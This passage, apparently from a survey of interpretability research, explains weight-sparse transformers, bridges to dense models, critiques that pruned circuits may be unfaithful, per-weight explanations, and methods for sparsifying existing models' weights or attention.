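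The larger obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of equal ability. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up those blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for dense multiplication can do about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for everything else. The training method also keeps dense gradients and a dense optimiser state, and it leaves many neurons permanently inactive. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists unstable training and poor scalability as the approach's main limitations.

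Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody will train a frontier model with sparse weights. They hope to build interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and to look for the same mechanisms in dense models.

### Bridges to a dense model

Bridges connect a sparse model to an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones, and a decoder converts them back. Gao and colleagues train the sparse model and the bridges together. In addition to training on text prediction, they convert the dense model's activations at one layer, run the remaining layers in the sparse model, and penalise any difference from the dense model's output. They do the same in the other direction.

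An experimenter can then choose a meaningful node in the sparse model and carry a change to it over to the dense one. If the node has activation $c$ on one prompt and $c'$ on a matched prompt, and $d$ is the direction that the decoder assigns to the node, the dense activation changes by

$$h \;\to\; h+s\,(c'-c)\,d,$$

where $s$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (a full patch). Gao and colleagues tried this on a four-layer dense model with a prompt that opens a string with a double quote. They moved the node for the quote type towards its single-quote value, and the dense model's probability of a single quote rose steeply. In another test, a node that is strongly negative on lines beginning with words such as "while" raised the probability of a colon after "return True", though less steeply.

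This is close to a subspace swap, except that the size of the change comes from the sparse model, so the patch can push the dense model further along $d$ than either prompt would. The result shows that the dense model responds to the direction as expected, but it is weaker evidence that the dense model handles quotes by the same steps. Gao and colleagues describe the bridge results as preliminary and report only these two tests in detail.

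### Do pruned circuits match the model?

A circuit can solve a task without working the way the full model does, because pruning searches for any small set of nodes that gives the right answers. Drori (2026), in the LessWrong post *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. The tasks were choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, a simplified names task with "him" and "her", and predicting whether a sentence ends with a question mark. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits than a dense model, mostly held up. It held on both pronoun tasks, but on the question task only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and by a smaller margin.

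Drori then looked for mismatches between the circuits and the models. One test used a nonsense task in which the right answer was "when" after "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after the same sentence with a male name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, compared with about 10 nodes for the real pronoun task. The model had never learned the nonsense rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

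In another circuit, the full model's head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The pruned version has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. The pruned circuit still gives the right answer because its remaining value nodes are active almost only on names, but it omits the step the full model uses to find the name.

Some nodes also had different meanings in the pruned and full models. One node in the names circuit was negative on female names in the pruned model and positive on male names in the full model. Another node's activation at the last token reflected the first person's gender in the pruned model but did not depend on the first name in the full model.

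The most damaging test used new prompts. Drori had pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", in which the two names always have opposite genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender prompts right, so it must mostly use the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random starts, and many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss got almost every same-gender prompt wrong.

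### Normalisation and the choice of ablation

Part of the problem comes from the final normalisation layer. For example, the nodes that favour the right answer might write 5 in total to a stream of length 20. Pruning might keep nodes that write only 1 but remove so much else that the length falls to 4. The normalised contribution is 0.25 in both cases, so the logit is the same even though the remaining nodes write a fifth as much. When Drori held the normalisation scales at their values from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits generalised better to same-gender prompts in the larger of two models but worse in the smaller one, so freezing the scales did not fix the mismatch. Gao and colleagues rescale the logits at the end of pruning, which could allow a similar shortcut.

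Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Zeroing usually gave Drori smaller circuits, though a commenter on Drori's post had generally found that averages did. Drori later suspected that averages would have given more faithful circuits, with about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. These results therefore do not show how often Gao and colleagues' circuits fail in the same way.

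Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply, but they had already conceded part of the point in their paper. A stricter test would require the result to stay the same when a node outside the circuit takes any value it has on ordinary text, not only its average. They found this much harder to satisfy in early experiments. They argue that averages are still a reasonable test, because pushing a model into unusual states should harm its performance far more often than help it. Drori's nonsense task is a counterexample, because a search over thousands of nodes can find the rare combinations that help.

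Another comment on the post proposes a remedy in which the researcher picks the nodes to keep, and an adversary then chooses which of the others to remove to maximize the loss. A circuit that works only because certain removals cancel each other would fail this test.

The criticism affects some of Gao and colleagues' results more than others. The bracket circuit predicted errors that then occurred in the unpruned model, which is good evidence that the full model uses it. The 16-fold reduction depends entirely on the pruning method, and Drori recommends measuring it again with a method that finds faithful circuits. Drori objects to the pruning algorithm and leaves open whether training with sparse weights is worthwhile.

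### Explaining one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual MLP weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, run the model on ordinary text, and find the tokens where the prediction changes most. A language model then proposes up to 100 short Python functions that describe those places, for example "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

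To test a function $f$, they keep the weight at zero everywhere except where $f$ is true:

$$\text{recovery}=1-\frac{\mathrm{CE}_f-\mathrm{CE}_0}{\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing}-\mathrm{CE}_0}.$$

$\mathrm{CE}_0$ is the normal loss, $\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing}$ the loss without the weight, and $\mathrm{CE}_f$ the loss with the weight restored only where $f$ is true. Recovery is the fraction of the added loss that this restoration removes, $(\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing} - \mathrm{CE}_f)/(\mathrm{CE}_{\varnothing} - \mathrm{CE}_0)$. The inverse is the same fraction with the weight restored everywhere else, and it should be low. For example, if the loss is 2.000 normally, 2.010 without the weight, 2.001 with it restored where $f$ is true, and 2.008 with it restored everywhere else, the recovery is 0.9 and the inverse is 0.2. A weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75, the inverse is at most 0.25, and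 $f$ is true at no more than half of all tokens.

The table gives the share of nonzero weights that passed when tested on text not used to train the language model. The stricter test repeats the measurement on ten samples and requires a reliably high average.

| Model | One new sample | Stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories (from Drori) | 17.2% | 9.6% |
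| Dense, stories (from Drori) | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The models ranked the same whichever of four language models proposed the functions, but the percentages changed by up to about 30 points. The paper's abstract gives 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. The comparison between models is therefore more reliable than any single figure. The paper also concludes that the great majority of the parameters in its sparse models have explanations, which is true mainly because 98% to 99% of them are zero.

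The method explains when a weight matters but not what it computes. Its functions mostly use one or two neighbouring tokens, so they miss weights that depend on longer context. Still, the results show that a neuron can be too coarse a unit for patching. One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the functions for its nine input weights distinguish numbers with one, two and three digits, among other cases. Patching the neuron's activation replaces all of these contributions together.

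### Making existing models sparse

Training a sparse model from scratch takes so much compute that several groups start from a trained dense one instead. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix $W$ with the product of two sparse ones, $W\approx AB$. For an input $h$, the output becomes a sum over units:

$$hW\approx\sum_i z_i\,B_{i,:},\qquad z_i=h\,A_{:,i}.$$

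Unit $i$ reads a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. Patching $z_i$ changes only that unit's term, so units are as easy to patch as attention heads. They can still interact in the nonlinear function that follows, as Yan and colleagues found for the matrix that feeds the MLP's neurons.

Yan and colleagues first replaced a single MLP matrix with a sparse replacement in GPT-2 small, three Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3.5-27B. At the same loss, the resulting circuits needed fewer edges than circuits of transcoder features, and building the replacement took less than 1% as much text as training the transcoders. Exact factorisations into dense matrices needed more edges, so the benefit comes from the sparsity.

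Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, a harder test because small errors add up across layers. The loss was 3.90 at first and fell to 3.44 after they tuned the nonzero values. A model of the same size and with as many nonzero weights, but trained sparse from the start, reached 3.45. Its training used 2.9 billion tokens, versus 21 million for the replacement, not counting GPT-2's own training. About 68% of the weights were zero, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models, so the comparison does not cover the sparsity levels at which their circuits are simplest. On two of four tasks, removing the circuit found in the model trained sparse had almost no effect or improved performance.

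*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that pruning a vision transformer made its weights more modular but not its computation. A small number of weights therefore does not guarantee a simple mechanism.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, leave the weights dense and make the attention patterns sparse. They add a gate $G_{tp}$, either 0 or 1, to every link between two tokens:

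$$o_t=\Big(\sum_p G_{tp}\,A_{tp}\,v_p\Big)W_O .$$

The probability that a gate is open depends on the match between query and key. Further training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the loss at a set target. GPT-2 ended with 0.22% of its links open, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. OLMo-7B kept 0.44% open, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

To find circuits, Draye and colleagues patched each head with its activation from a corrupted prompt, ranked the heads by effect, and kept the top-ranked heads needed to reproduce 90% of the logit difference. Copying a sequence of letters took 61 heads in the original GPT-2 and 9 in the sparse one. Across the other tasks, including the names task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. Some of the reduction in links is automatic, since training had already turned off more than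 99% of them.

Sparse attention also makes attribution graphs easier to read. In the graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence of "large" on the answer, compared with more than 40 in the original model. Finding which heads carry a graph's edges took minutes instead of hours, because a closed link has no effect.

A closed gate removes a link completely, which should make zero ablation less artificial, as with gated attention. But a small patch to a query or key can open or close a gate and make the head's output jump, as an expert layer's output does when its router switches experts. The circuits come from the retrained model. The original GPT-2 has a similar loss, but it may not copy letters with the same nine heads.
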